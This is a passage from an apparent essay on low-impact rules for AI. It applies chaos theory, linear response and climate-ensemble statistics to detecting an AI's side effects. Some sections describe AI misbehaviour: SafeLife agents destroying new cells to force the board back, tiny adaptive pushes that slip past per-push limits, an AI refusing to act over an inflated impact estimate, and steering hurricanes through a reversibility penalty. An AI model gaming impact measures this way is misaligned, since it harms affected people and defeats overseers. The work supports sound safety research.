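For $n = 0$ the integral is one half, so the term is −π. For every larger $n$ the integrand is a product of two sine waves that complete different whole numbers of cycles, so the integral is exactly 0. The sum is therefore −π, and a forcing of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ moves the average of $A$ from 0 to about −0.003.

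| Steps since the push | Largest effect on $A$ per unit of displacement, for one trajectory | Average effect of the push on $A$, divided by ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | −3.14 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 201 | 0 |
| 10 | 6,434 | 0 |
| 20 | 6.6 million | 0 |

Two trajectories that start 0.001 apart are on opposite sides of the circle within about ten steps, so the forcing soon produces a completely different sequence of numbers. The long-run frequencies of those numbers hardly change. To a close approximation, the forced map has the density $1 - 2\pi\varepsilon\cos(2\pi x)$, and its total variation distance from an even spread is $2\varepsilon$, or 0.002. The largest change is in the probability that the number lies between a quarter and three quarters, which rises from 0.5 to 0.502 and stays there. If the AI pushes only once, that probability is 0.502 for one step and almost exactly 0.5 at the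 next.

### Van Kampen's objection

In 1971 the physicist Nico van Kampen published "The Case Against Linear Response Theory". *Steady-State Electrical Conduction in the Periodic Lorentz Gas*, by Chernov, Eyink and colleagues, presents his argument, which is about electrons that move freely through a conductor except when they hit impurities. Over a time $t$, an electric field $E$ shifts an electron of charge $e$ and mass $m$ by at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(eE/m)t^2$. Once this shift is comparable to the distance between impurities, the electron hits different ones, and its path is unrelated to the one it would have taken without the field. Van Kampen concluded that linear response theory could justify a current proportional to the field only if the field was below about $10^{-18}$ volts per centimetre. But the current is also proportional to the field (Ohm's law) in ordinary copper wires, where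 the field can be a hundred trillion times stronger.

The same objection would apply to an AI's waste heat. If linear response required every trajectory to stay close to its undisturbed course, the theory would work for a few weeks at most, or only for extremely small amounts of heat. Nobody could then use it to work out how much heating a rule should allow.

The usual reply is that van Kampen considered single trajectories, whereas the theory concerns averages over many. *Fluctuation-Dissipation* (2008) explains that the Lyapunov exponent tracks only the size of the gap between trajectories, while the response of an average also depends on the gap's sign. Positive and negative gaps can therefore cancel in the average, as they did in the table.

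The derivation in *Fluctuation-Dissipation* also avoids any assumption that the gap stays small. Suppose a nudge moves every starting state by $\Delta$. It turns the density of starting states from $\rho(x)$ into $\rho(x - \Delta)$. Write $x_0$ for the starting state and $x_t$ for the state after time $t$ without the nudge. The nudge changes the average of $A$ at time $t$ by exactly

$$\left\langle A(x_t)\,\frac{\rho(x_0-\Delta)-\rho(x_0)}{\rho(x_0)}\right\rangle.$$

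We only need to approximate the density near each starting state by a straight line to make this proportional to $\Delta$. That works if $\Delta$ is small compared with the width of the distribution. The approximation is excellent for a nudge of a millionth of a degree in a climate with a ten-degree spread, and it doesn't get worse with time. If the system is mixing, $x_t$ also becomes unrelated to $x_0$, and because the fraction has an average of 0, the whole expression goes to 0. The physicist Ryogo Kubo put it this way: instability "favors the stability of distribution functions".

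This derivation needs a smooth density, which a strictly deterministic system with dissipation doesn't have, because its attractor has zero volume in state space. Real systems always have a little random noise, which smooths the density.

Chernov and colleagues proved that van Kampen's argument fails for a particle that bounces between fixed obstacles in an electric field while a frictional force keeps its speed constant. Nearby trajectories separate exponentially, yet for a weak enough field the current is proportional to the field. They also suggest that van Kampen compared the wrong pair of trajectories, since he used the same starting point with and without the field. When a small forcing is added to a smooth, strongly hyperbolic system, each original trajectory has a forced partner that starts at a slightly different point and stays close to it forever, apart from a slight change of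 pace. If the atmosphere behaves like this, the weather with an AI's waste heat is very close to weather that could have occurred without it.

Part of the objection still holds. *Response theory* (2020) calls it fully justified against any derivation that treats individual trajectories as linear, and expects linear response only at scales where noise has had time to act. *A soluble model of a Non-Equilibrium Steady State* (2024) studies a charged particle in a random landscape of forces and finds that linear response holds only if friction and noise connect the particle to its surroundings. The atmosphere meets that condition, since it has friction throughout, absorbs sunlight and loses heat to space.

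The harder problem is the long-time one, which *Miniatures on Open Quantum Systems* (2026) describes as whether we may swap the limit of zero forcing with the limit of infinite time. The fixed-time formula takes the forcing to zero at a fixed time, but a climate under a lasting forcing requires the opposite order, because the forcing has a definite size while time goes to infinity. Ruelle's conditions guarantee that the two orders agree. For the climate, we assume this agreement as part of the chaotic hypothesis.

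### Why not to differentiate a single simulation

In *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic system*, Lea, Allen and Haine (2000) measured both kinds of sensitivity in Lorenz's 1963 model of an overturning fluid. They varied the parameter $r$, which represents the temperature difference between the bottom and the top, and recorded the average of the variable $z$, which is related to the heat flow. In runs of 131 time units, which circle the attractor about a hundred times, the average of $z$ rose almost linearly with $r$, with a slope of about 0.96.

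They then calculated the derivative of the same average along each individual trajectory. They used the adjoint method, which calculates how sensitive one output is to all the inputs at once and takes much less computation than a separate run for each input.

| Length of run | Distance covered | Gradient along one trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | part of one circuit | far too small |
| 0.44 | one circuit | roughly right, with errors of around 100 per cent |
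| 2.26 | several circuits | peaks near ±10,000 |
| 131 | about 100 circuits | around $10^{100}$ |

The gradients grew at the rate of the model's Lyapunov exponent, so more computing time made them worse.

A slope of 0.96 and a gradient of $10^{100}$ can both be correct, because a graph of the average against $r$ is a gently rising line covered in tiny, extremely steep wiggles. When Lea and colleagues raised $r$ from 57 to 57.175, for example, the average over one run of a few circuits fell, although the long-run average rises by about 0.17. Longer runs make the wiggles lower but steeper, so the line looks smoother even as its exact derivative grows without limit.

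*Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic ocean circulation model* reports the same pattern for wind-driven ocean currents. With weak winds, the model was not chaotic and both methods converged. With stronger winds, only the direct comparison of runs converged.

An AI that estimated the impact of its waste heat by differentiating one long simulation could get an enormous number for a harmless amount of heat and refuse to do anything. It should instead compare two long runs, or two ensembles, one with extra heat and one without, using enough heat for the effect to stand out from the chaotic fluctuations.

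Short runs can also underestimate the effect of a forcing. Lea and colleagues cite a 1986 study that applied the adjoint method to a ten-day simulation with fixed sea temperatures. It found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm near-surface air by 0.12 degrees, whereas models that also let the ocean warm gave 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. Lorenz had made an exception to his shortcut for this case, since much of the effect of carbon dioxide comes through the sea. A rule that judged a forcing after ten days could underestimate its effect by a factor of between 12 and 38.

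Lea and colleagues partly solved this problem by cutting the long run into 299 segments of one circuit each and averaging the gradients calculated for each segment. Over part of the range of $r$, the result was within about 10 per cent of the true slope, but they doubted that the method would be reliable in more complex models. In *Feasibility analysis of ensemble sensitivity computation in turbulent flows* (2018), Chandramoorthy, Fernandez and colleagues estimated how much computation it would need for several turbulent flows and found it intractable in every case, even under optimistic assumptions. More recent methods, such as the one in *A stabilized march approach to adjoint-based sensitivity analysis of chaotic flows* (2025), differentiate along a "shadowing" trajectory, which stays close to the original when the forcing changes.

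### Cooling a data centre

In one test case for low-impact rules, based on an example in *Low impact*, an AI must cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the building normally, or start an ice age, which would cool the building more efficiently. A good rule should make the AI choose normal cooling, but an exact-state rule can't distinguish that from starting an ice age.

Suppose the data centre uses one gigawatt of electricity, all of which ends up as heat. The Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square metres, so the heat comes to about 2 millionths of a watt per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds a little under 4 watts per square metre. If that doubling warms the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees and the response is linear, the data centre warms it by about 1 to 2 millionths of a degree. The last ice age was about five or six degrees colder than the centuries before industrialisation,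 a change over two million times as large.

We can measure both changes by total variation distance. The Earth's average temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 degrees. Normal cooling shifts it by 1.5 millionths of a degree, which gives a distance of about 0.000006 for any one year, while an ice age gives a distance of almost exactly 1. Suppose normal cooling scores 0.9 on the task, the ice age scores 1 and doing nothing scores 0. Any penalty weight above 0.1 makes the AI prefer normal cooling to the ice age, and any weight below 150,000 makes it prefer normal cooling to doing nothing. The designers therefore don't need to choose the weight precisely.

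Heating near the building is much greater than the global average. If the heat stayed within one square kilometre, it would amount to 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as the midday sun, day and night. The wind carries most of it away, but the neighbourhood's climate still changes for as long as the data centre runs. If the list of outside variables includes the temperature in nearby streets, normal cooling of the data centre may break the rule. The designers then have to decide how much local warming to accept as part of the task.

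The source of the electricity matters too. A gas-fired power station that supplies one gigawatt all year emits about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the Earth by a little under half a degree, so each year of operation adds about 1.6 millionths of a degree. The waste heat has a similar effect, but that fades after the machines stop, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. An act that is over in a year can therefore be a lasting forcing, so the rule has to depend on how long the changed conditions last.

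Small forcings also add up when the response is linear. After 30 years, emissions from one gas-powered data centre have warmed the Earth by about 0.00005 degrees, and those from a thousand by 0.05 degrees. A rule that allowed each AI to cause 0.0001 degrees of warming would permit all thousand. One-off nudges don't add up this way, because the disturbance from starting up a thousand data centres has the same effect on the climate as that from starting up one.

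### Small pushes at chosen moments

Linear response theory covers a fixed, smooth pattern of pushes as their size shrinks towards zero. An AI that watches a chaotic system can instead choose its pushes based on what it sees, and even very small pushes chosen this way can greatly change the system's statistics.

In another example using the plain doubling map, the AI can add or subtract at most 0.001 after each doubling. It waits until the number lands within 0.001 of 0, which takes about a thousand steps on average, and then pushes it to exactly 0. The number stays there because twice 0 is 0. If random disturbances of a billionth keep moving it away, the AI can cancel each one with a push of a few billionths. The average of $\cos(2\pi x)$ goes from 0 to 1, whereas the earlier forcing of 0.001 changed it by only 0.003.

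"Always 0" was already an invariant measure of the doubling map but, like "always two thirds" for Lorenz's toy rule, it had no practical importance until the AI made it stable. Halving the maximum push doubles the average wait but doesn't reduce the eventual effect, so the effect is not proportional to the size of the pushes.

An AI would need extremely good observations and forecasts to do this to the weather, but smaller chaotic systems may be easier to control. For such systems, a limit on the size of each push would not be enough. The law of motion for the world with the AI has to include how the AI reacts to what it sees. When it does, the long-run total variation distance in this example is almost 1, even though no push was larger than 0.001.

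## Measuring a shift in statistics

The direct way to check whether an AI has changed the statistics is to simulate the world many times with the AI's act and many times without it, then compare the two ensembles. Detecting a small shift takes an enormous number of runs, so testers may prefer to calculate the shift from the system's natural fluctuations or look for it in the record of the real world.

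### Two ensembles

Climate scientists already run large ensembles. *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project* (Kay, Deser and colleagues, 2015) describes 30 runs of one climate model from 1920 to 2100, all with the same greenhouse gases and other outside conditions. To make the runs diverge, the team changed the starting air temperatures in 28 of them by about $10^{-14}$ of a degree, roughly the size of a computer's rounding error. *40 Earths* (Snider, 2016) describes a set of 40 runs and quotes Deser as saying of the change that "you could never measure it".

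By 2100 the planet has warmed by about 5 degrees in all 30 runs, with a spread of only 0.4 degrees. Individual regions vary far more. Between 1979 and 2012, winters on the East Coast of the United States warm by about 3 degrees in one run and cool by about 3 degrees in another. Much of Eurasia cools by nearly 2 degrees in one run and warms by about 3 in another.

A tester who simulated the world once with an AI and once without it might get those two East Coast results and conclude that the AI had cooled the region by 6 degrees, when a rounding error could have produced the same difference. A regional trend over a few decades therefore behaves like weather, and a distributional rule can protect only the probabilities of the possible trends.

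Changing only the air temperature ignores uncertainty about the ocean. The atmosphere loses all trace of its starting state within weeks, but Kay and colleagues note that the deep ocean can take up to several thousand years. *Insights from Earth system model initial-condition large ensembles and future prospects* (Deser, Lehner and Rodgers, 2020) distinguishes "micro" ensembles, whose runs share one ocean state, from "macro" ensembles, whose runs start from several. A newer version of the project combines the two. According to the Climate Data Gateway, an archive of model output, ten runs start from ten different years of a long simulation. Another 80 start from four other years, 20 from each, with tiny temperature differences between runs that share a starting year.

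A micro ensemble suits a question about the next few years if we know the present state of the ocean. A macro ensemble is safer for an AI that may start at any time and run for a century, because the AI's effect might depend on the state of the ocean.

### How many runs a test needs

Discussing the effects of greenhouse gases, Deser and colleagues write that averaging out natural variability often takes 10 to 100 runs, depending on the variable, region and period. An AI's effects may be far smaller and so require many more runs, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift.

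Suppose an outside variable has a standard deviation $s$, and each ensemble has $N$ independent runs. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/N}$. For a shift of size $D$ to equal two standard errors, each ensemble needs

$$N = 2\left(\frac{2s}{D}\right)^2$$

runs. In the earlier example of the forced doubling map, a forcing of 0.001 moved the average of $\cos(2\pi x)$ by about 0.003, and the standard deviation of that variable is about 0.7. Detecting the shift takes about 436,000 draws with the forcing and as many without it, or some 870,000 in all. Even then the test misses the shift half the time, because the measured difference falls below the true one as often as above it. Catching the shift 80 per cent of the time takes about 1.7 million draws.

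Testers can use fewer runs if they start each pair, one with the act and one without, from the same state. If the paired runs have a correlation of 0.99, the test needs only a hundredth as many runs as with independent runs. But chaos soon reduces the correlation to zero, so pairing saves runs when testing for a change in next week's weather, but not for a lasting change in climate.

The data centre's heat warms the Earth by about 1.5 millionths of a degree, which is hard to detect because the yearly average temperature varies with a standard deviation of about 0.1 degrees. To measure it, testers can simulate many data centres at once and divide the resulting warming by their number.

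| Data centres simulated | Shift in global temperature (degrees) | Independent years in each ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000015 | 36 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 36,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.15 | 4 |

The division is valid only if the response is linear. A careful tester would use at least two amounts of heat and check that twice the heat causes twice the shift.

Total variation distance is also hard to estimate, because two finite ensembles differ even when the AI has done nothing. Suppose testers simulate 1,000 hurricane seasons with the AI and 1,000 without it, and each of the 100 towns is equally likely to be hit in both. Each town is hit about ten times in each ensemble, give or take three. With $K$ equally likely towns and $N$ seasons in each ensemble, the measured distance is about $\sqrt{K/(\pi N)}$, or 0.18 here, although the true distance is zero. Reducing this error to 0.01 would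 take about 320,000 seasons in each ensemble.

A permutation test keeps the tester from blaming the AI for sampling error. The tester pools all 2,000 seasons, splits them at random into two groups of 1,000, and measures the distance between the groups. Repeating this many times shows how large a distance chance alone produces. If the real ensembles are no further apart than that, the test has found no evidence of a shift, although a shift smaller than the sampling error could still exist.

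### Learning the response from natural fluctuations

Sometimes we can predict how a system would respond to a push by observing it undisturbed. In the example of dry and wet days, 40 per cent of each day's push carried over to the next day. This equals the correlation between one day and the next in the undisturbed weather, so an observer could have found it without pushing anything. The correlations after one, two and three days are 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064, and so on for later days. Adding all of them to 1 and multiplying by the daily push of 0.01 gives 0.0167, the same long-run shift as before.

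The fluctuation-dissipation theorem generalizes this. The previous section gave an exact formula for the effect of a nudge, which involved the relative change in the density of starting states. For a small nudge, that relative change is proportional to the slope of the logarithm of the density. If $\rho$ is the density of the undisturbed system, a nudge in the direction of $x$ changes the average of $A$ after a time $t$, per unit of nudge, by

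$$R(t) = \bigl\langle A(x_t)\,B(x_0)\bigr\rangle_0, \qquad B(x) = -\frac{d\ln\rho(x)}{dx}.$$

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the undisturbed system. If $\rho$ is a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then $B(x) = (x-m)/s^2$, and the response of $x$ is its correlation with its own earlier value.

If the push varies from place to place as $u(x)$, then $B = -u' - u\,(\ln\rho)'$. The forced doubling map has $u(x) = \sin(2\pi x)$ and a flat density, so $B(x) = -2\pi\cos(2\pi x)$. The average of $A$ times $B$ is −π immediately and 0 at every later step, which matches the slope from Ruelle's formula. A tester could estimate this slope with a standard error of about 5 per cent by following 3,000 random starting numbers for five steps each, without any forcing. This takes far less data than the 870,000 draws needed to barely detect a forcing of 0.001.

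*Data-driven methods for computation of optimal linear response in high-dimensional dynamical systems* (Froyland, Giannakis and Peters, 2026) traces early versions of the theorem to physicists of the 1950s who studied systems in thermal equilibrium. In 1975, the meteorologist Cecil Leith proposed using it for the climate. He argued that it could work for certain large-scale variables even though the atmosphere is not in equilibrium.

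Like the formula for a nudge, the theorem fails for a dissipative system without noise. Lucarini (2026) explains in *Linear Response and Optimal Fingerprinting for Nonautonomous Systems* that the system's own fluctuations stay on the attractor, but a forcing generally also pushes the system off it. The fluctuations therefore don't show how the system would respond to that part of the forcing.

A little noise restores the theorem in principle, because the system then makes small excursions off the attractor. But using the theorem requires measuring those excursions. Suppose that in one direction they have a standard deviation of 0.001 degrees, while the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees. The errors add to the variance but not to the correlation between successive readings, so the estimated response is about 100 times too small, and a harmful forcing could pass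 the test.

Dividing the possible states into boxes can also make an effect look briefer than it is. In *A General Framework for Linking Free and Forced Fluctuations via Koopmanism*, Lucarini, Santos Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) added weak noise to Lorenz's 1963 model and recorded ten million states. They sorted these into boxes with sides of 4, 2 and 1 units. The system visited about 450, 2,000 and 10,000 boxes, respectively. Disturbances appeared to fade faster with larger boxes, because these act like extra noise. A tester should therefore repeat the calculation with smaller boxes before concluding that an AI's effect will soon fade.

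### Predicting a whole distribution

An AI could give a town more heatwaves without changing its average temperature, by widening the spread of temperatures. A distributional rule therefore needs to consider more than how the average responds. *Predicting Forced Responses of Probability Distributions via the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem* (Giorgini, Falasca and Souza, 2025) applies the theorem to a distribution's mean, variance, lopsidedness and heaviness of tails.

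The difficult part is estimating the slope of $\ln\rho$, which machine-learning researchers call the score. Giorgini and colleagues add a small random displacement to every recorded state, sort the displaced points into groups of neighbours, and average the displacements in each group. If the points in a group have mostly moved to the right, more of the original states must lie to the left, so the density rises toward the left. A small neural network interpolates the score between groups.

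They tried this on three simplified models with random noise: a one-variable model of slow climate variations, a three-variable model of El Niño, and a six-variable model of an atmosphere that switches between flow patterns. They got the true response from an exact formula for the first model, and from simulated ensembles with and without the disturbance for the other two. The responses computed with the learned score closely matched the true ones in all three models.

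Earlier studies often replaced the true density with a bell curve. In the one-variable and six-variable models, this approximation predicted the mean well but not the spread or the shape. In the El Niño model, where the disturbance weakened the damping of wind bursts by 20 per cent, its prediction of the mean was visibly wrong too. A tester who used the bell curve might therefore clear an AI that had changed only the frequency of extremes.

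Giorgini and colleagues reconstructed the whole disturbed distribution only for the one-variable model. They raised a constant push in its equation from 0.6 to as much as 0.72. Their predictions were close up to 0.66 and steadily worsened above that. At 0.66, the total variation distance between the model's exact disturbed density and the undisturbed one is about 0.06. A rule that limits this distance to 0.01 would stay well inside the range where the method works, at least in this model.

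The method needs a long record and the full state of the system, and we have neither for the real climate. It also becomes harder with every extra variable. The researchers used 348 groups for one variable, 7,353 for three and 30,309 for six. They recommend choosing a few slow, large-scale variables and treating the rest as noise. This choice requires a physicist's judgement, and it is the opposite of Armstrong and Levinstein's advice to list millions of variables.

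### One experiment for many schedules

Testers who have a model can also measure $R(t)$ by experiment. Climate scientists call it the Green's function. Ragone and Lucarini (2026), in *A mathematical framework for dynamic emergent constraints in climate science*, explain that one Green's function gives the linear response to every schedule $f$ of the same kind of forcing:

$$\delta A(t) = \int_0^t R(s)\,f(t-s)\,ds.$$

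Suppose a simulation shows that constant heating would eventually warm a region by 1 degree, and that 63 per cent of the remaining warming happens in each ten-year period. If a data centre supplies this heating for ten years and then closes, the region will be 0.63 degrees warmer when it closes and 0.23 degrees warmer ten years later than it would have been without the data centre. The tester can calculate these figures without another simulation, and can do the same for a data centre that runs only at night or grows every year.

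Whoever monitors an AI may not know what forcing it is applying. Ragone and Lucarini derive the conditions under which the response of one variable, such as global rainfall, can be calculated from the past response of another, such as global temperature, without knowing the forcing. This fails for some pairs of variables because the calculation would also need future values of the second variable. Averaging both variables over longer periods can remove the problem, but it misses short-lived changes.

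### When the baseline is already changing

So far we have assumed that the world without the AI has fixed statistics. The real climate is warming with or without the AI, so it has no invariant measure. To apply the distributional rule, we still need a baseline probability distribution for each date.

The example of dry and wet days shows where such a probability comes from. Suppose the chance of a dry day after a wet one and the chance of a dry day after a dry one have both been rising by 0.0006 a day for months, and have now reached 0.4 and 0.8. We can calculate the chance that today is dry by starting from any guess about the weather on a past day. If we start ten days ago, "certainly dry" and "certainly wet" give answers for today that differ by only 0.0001. As we start further back, the guess matters less and the answer settles at 0.665.

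Mathematicians call this procedure a pullback, and they call the distribution it gives for one date a snapshot measure. In a deterministic system, the states that remain possible on that date make up the snapshot attractor. A snapshot measure can differ from the invariant measure for today's conditions. If conditions stopped changing today, the share of dry days would settle at 0.667. The share in the snapshot measure is slightly lower because the weather has not fully adjusted to the changing conditions.

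An AI that adds 0.01 to the chance of a dry day every day eventually raises each date's snapshot by 0.0167. The comparison between the two worlds is well defined even though the statistics of both keep changing. Lucarini gives the general rule for a system with a finite number of states. Let $\nu_j$ be the baseline snapshot on day $j$, $M_j$ the table of transition probabilities for that day, and $m_j$ the change that a forcing of unit strength makes to the table. The shift $\sigma_j$, per unit of forcing, is then

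$$\sigma_j = M_{j-1}\,\sigma_{j-1} + m_{j-1}\,\nu_{j-1},$$

which is whatever remains of yesterday's shift plus the effect of yesterday's push.

The effect of a push can depend heavily on its timing. If 40 per cent of an effect carries over to the next day in summer and 80 per cent in winter, a daily push of 0.01 builds up to 0.0167 in summer and 0.05 in winter. A tester who used the average of 60 per cent all year would predict 0.025, which is too high for summer and half the correct value for winter.

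This formula requires each day's law to bring any two distributions closer together by at least some fixed proportion. This is stronger than the earlier result that total variation distance never grows. Galatolo and Lucarini (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Linear Response Theory for Nonautonomous Systems*, prove a version of the formula for a much wider class of systems, with or without noise, and call the condition "loss of memory". Their examples include sequences of changing maps that stretch everywhere, as the doubling map does, and a simple, noisy climate model that tracks temperature by latitude. Nobody has proved that a full model of the atmosphere and ocean meets the condition.

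### Finding the AI in a single record

Once an AI has been running for years, a regulator has the record of only one world, in which the AI's effects are mixed with everyone else's. Climate scientists have the same difficulty in separating the effects of greenhouse gases, volcanoes and the sun. They use a method called optimal fingerprinting, which relies on different causes having different patterns in space and time. If $y$ is the observed change in many places and $x_k$ is the pattern that cause $k$ would produce, the method finds the amounts $a_k$ that best fit

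$$y = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + \text{natural variation}.$$

Suppose carbon dioxide warms the north and south of a country equally, while an AI's waste heat warms only the north. The north has warmed by 1.3 degrees and the south by 1.0. The best estimate is that carbon dioxide caused 1.0 degrees of warming in both places and the AI caused 0.3 in the north. If the two regions' temperatures also vary naturally and independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, the estimate for the AI has a standard error of 0.28, so the 0.3 could easily be chance. If the natural variations have a correlation of 0.9, most of the variation cancels when we subtract the south's warming from the north's, and the standard error falls to 0.09. With more places than causes, the method gives most weight to the combinations of temperatures that natural variation affects least.

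The usual version assumes that the climate would otherwise be steady. Lucarini extends it to a baseline that is already changing, and finds that the equations stay almost the same. He tests it in a simple climate model whose baseline includes the sunspot cycle and volcanic eruptions. He then adds rising carbon dioxide, which warms the whole planet, and aerosols, which mainly cool the northern mid-latitudes. The carbon dioxide mostly hides the aerosols' effect, but the method separates the two because their patterns differ.

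This method can fail to identify an AI's effects for two reasons. They may be too small to show up in any record we could keep, as a single data centre's would be, or they may have the same pattern as the effects of something else. Carbon dioxide from a gas-fired power station that supplies an AI warms the planet exactly as carbon dioxide from cars does, so the regulator could not identify the AI's share by analysing temperatures and would have to read the power station's gas meter.

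### SafeLife's score and what it revealed

SafeLife, the grid game described earlier, already scores side effects by comparing distributions with and without the AI. Wainwright and Eckersley estimate each distribution from the last 1,000 steps of a single run, so they average over time instead of over an ensemble of runs. Their justification is that patterns on such a small board soon settle down, repeat or churn rapidly. On a board with slower changes, 1,000 steps could miss most of what the AI had done.

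Because their score treats each square separately, it can't detect a change in how squares are related. If two neighbouring squares are each alive half the time, the score is the same whether they are always alive together or never alive together. The score also has a sampling error like that of the 100 towns. A randomly churning region scores about 0.1 even if the AI never touches it, and this error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps.

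Wainwright and Eckersley trained some AIs without any penalty and others with a penalty for every square that differed from its starting state. This penalty is a kind of exact-state rule with the starting board as its baseline. These results are for the task of removing patterns from boards that also contain random generators of new cells. All scores are fractions of the maximum.

| Penalty weight | Task completed | Damage to fragile patterns | Change to churning regions |
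|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without a penalty, the AI's effect on the churning regions was no larger than the sampling error. With a penalty weight of 0.5, to keep the board close to its starting state, the AI destroyed new cells as they appeared and almost eliminated the churning. This is a small-scale example of Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would force the world back towards a reference path. With a weight of 1.5, the AI did almost nothing. The same penalty worked better on boards without random generators, where a weight of 1.0 reduced the damage from 0.27 to 0.19 and the completed share of the task only from 0.76 to 0.70.

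Two papers from 2020 tried other ways of training an AI on SafeLife. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* used the game's step-by-step record of side effects to train a separate safety agent that could carry over to new tasks, and kept the time-averaged comparison for the final score. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* penalized changes in the AI's own ability to achieve a randomly generated goal, compared with doing nothing for one step. On boards with random generators, this AI earned 111 per cent as much reward as an AI without a penalty and caused 39 per cent as many side effects. An AI penalized for differences from the starting board usually earned no reward. The new penalty was less effective on some boards without generators, and on one task it removed only a quarter of the side effects.

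This penalty works with random generators partly because it is calculated by first estimating how well the AI could expect to do after acting and after waiting, and then taking the difference. But it measures what the AI could still achieve, which can stay the same when the probabilities of outside events change. The paper shows that the penalty is small for acts that the AI can easily reverse, so an AI that could turn a hurricane around at any moment might receive a very small penalty for each small turn towards a town.

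## Systems whose statistics jump or depend on where they start

The methods in the last two sections work if the outside world has a single set of long-run statistics, reaches it reasonably soon, and has statistics that shift in proportion to a small forcing. Some systems don't meet these requirements. Their statistics may change abruptly when conditions change slightly. They may have several sets of long-run statistics, and the starting state determines which one applies. Their response to a small forcing may be proportional but enormous, or their starting state may keep mattering for thousands of years. Each problem needs a different repair, so whoever writes a rule has to tell them apart.

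### A tiny forcing with a large effect

The standard example is the logistic map, which takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 to

$$f(x) = ax(1-x).$$

The number $a$, which is at most 4, represents the outside conditions. When $a$ is 4, the map is chaotic, and almost every starting number gives a long-run average of 0.5.

Suppose an AI's forcing lowers $a$ by about 0.0000006. From 1/2, the map goes almost to 1, then down to about 0.0000006, and then up roughly fourfold at each step until it is back near 1/2. At exactly the right value of $a$, these steps form a closed cycle of 12 numbers, most of them close to 0, with an average of 0.14. The cycle is stable because the map is flat at 1/2, which almost erases small errors. After millions of steps, nearly every starting number ends up in the cycle. A forcing of less than a millionth cuts the long-run average from 0.5 to 0.14, and some even smaller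 forcings bring it closer to 0.

Baladi (2014), in *Linear Response, Or Else*, cites a theorem by Thunberg about jumps of this kind. An AI would almost never cause this particular jump by accident, since the cycle is stable only within a range of $a$ about $10^{-13}$ wide. Random noise of a millionth at each step would also break up the cycle. But stable cycles exist arbitrarily close to every chaotic value of $a$.

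Linear response still fails if we ignore all the values of $a$ that have stable cycles. Baladi, Benedicks and Schnellmann proved that near certain chaotic values, including 4, some long-run averages shift in proportion to the square root of the change in $a$, at least along a sequence of ever closer chaotic values. The square root of a millionth is a thousandth, so the shift can be far larger than the change in $a$, and making that change a hundred times smaller makes the shift only ten times smaller. For typical chaotic values of $a$ and most of their chaotic neighbours, the shift is at most slightly larger than the square-root relation gives.

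The flat point at 1/2 causes this too. When $a$ is 3.8, the map squeezes all the numbers within 0.01 of 1/2 into a range about fifty times narrower, within 0.0004 of 0.95. This puts a sharp spike in the distribution at 0.95. The next step carries the spike to 0.18, the one after that to 0.56, and so on without end.

According to Gottwald and colleagues, later spikes are narrower and hold less probability, but they move further when $a$ changes slightly, because chaos stretches the displacement at every step. However small the change in $a$, some spikes move by more than their own width. If an event's boundary lies at a spike, as it does for "the number is below 0.56", the probability that crosses the boundary is proportional to the square root of the change in $a$. The doubling map has no flat point and no spikes, so its response to the earlier forcing was linear.

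The failure can be much milder in other systems. The graph of a tent map rises in a straight line to a peak, then falls in another. Some forcings of size $t$ that change the height of the peak shift averages by about $t\ln(1/t)$, so a forcing of one millionth can shift an average by about 14 millionths. *Linear response due to singularities* (2023) proves that linear response returns if the peak is a cusp. The shape of the law of motion at a single point can therefore determine whether the statistics vary smoothly, and nobody is likely to know that shape for a real system.

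A tester can look for this failure by checking whether the response follows a straight line. Gottwald and colleagues took 20 chaotic values of $a$ near 3.8, about four millionths apart, and measured the average of $x$ at each. A straight line fitted the averages to within sampling error when they used 100,000 observations per value, but it clearly did not fit when they used a million. Detecting the misfit reliably took about 600,000 observations.

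A variable designed to respond to just one spike reduced this to 30,000, but designing it required knowing where the spike was and how far it would move. Smaller forcings need more data, about eight times as much for a forcing one tenth the size.

A tester who finds a straight line may therefore have too little data to see that the response isn't linear. The line is still accurate to within the sampling error for the forcings and the variable tested, but it can mislead when used for other variables or much smaller forcings. Suppose the shift is exactly the square root of the forcing, so a forcing of 0.01 gives a shift of 0.1. By proportion, a forcing of 0.0001 should give a shift of 0.001, but it actually gives 0.01. A rule for such a system should limit the shift itself, and the tester should measure it at the forcing that the AI will apply.

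Gottwald and colleagues found that the fluctuation-dissipation theorem still produces an estimate when a system has no linear response, but the estimate is wrong and depends heavily on how the researcher samples the data.

### More than one possible climate

In the late 1960s, Lorenz called a system transitive if it has the same long-run statistics from almost any starting state, and intransitive if it has two or more sets of long-run statistics. In an intransitive system, a one-off nudge can permanently change the statistics even though external conditions stay the same.

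The Earth's climate may be intransitive. According to Lucarini and Bódai, today's sunlight and atmosphere would support at least two stable climates, the warm one we have and a "snowball" with ice over the whole planet. Ice reflects sunlight, so an icy planet absorbs less heat and stays cold, while one with little ice stays warm. Geological evidence suggests that the Earth entered the snowball state between about 1,000 million and 540 million years ago.

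Each stable climate has its own attractor, and the starting states that lead to it make up its basin. A nudge changes the long-run statistics only if it moves the state into another basin.

The boundary contains at least one edge state, which is like a mountain pass between two valleys. States exactly on the boundary move towards the edge state, but the slightest push off the boundary sends the system into one valley or the other. Lucarini and Bódai call the climate's edge states "Melancholia states", after the Lars von Trier film.

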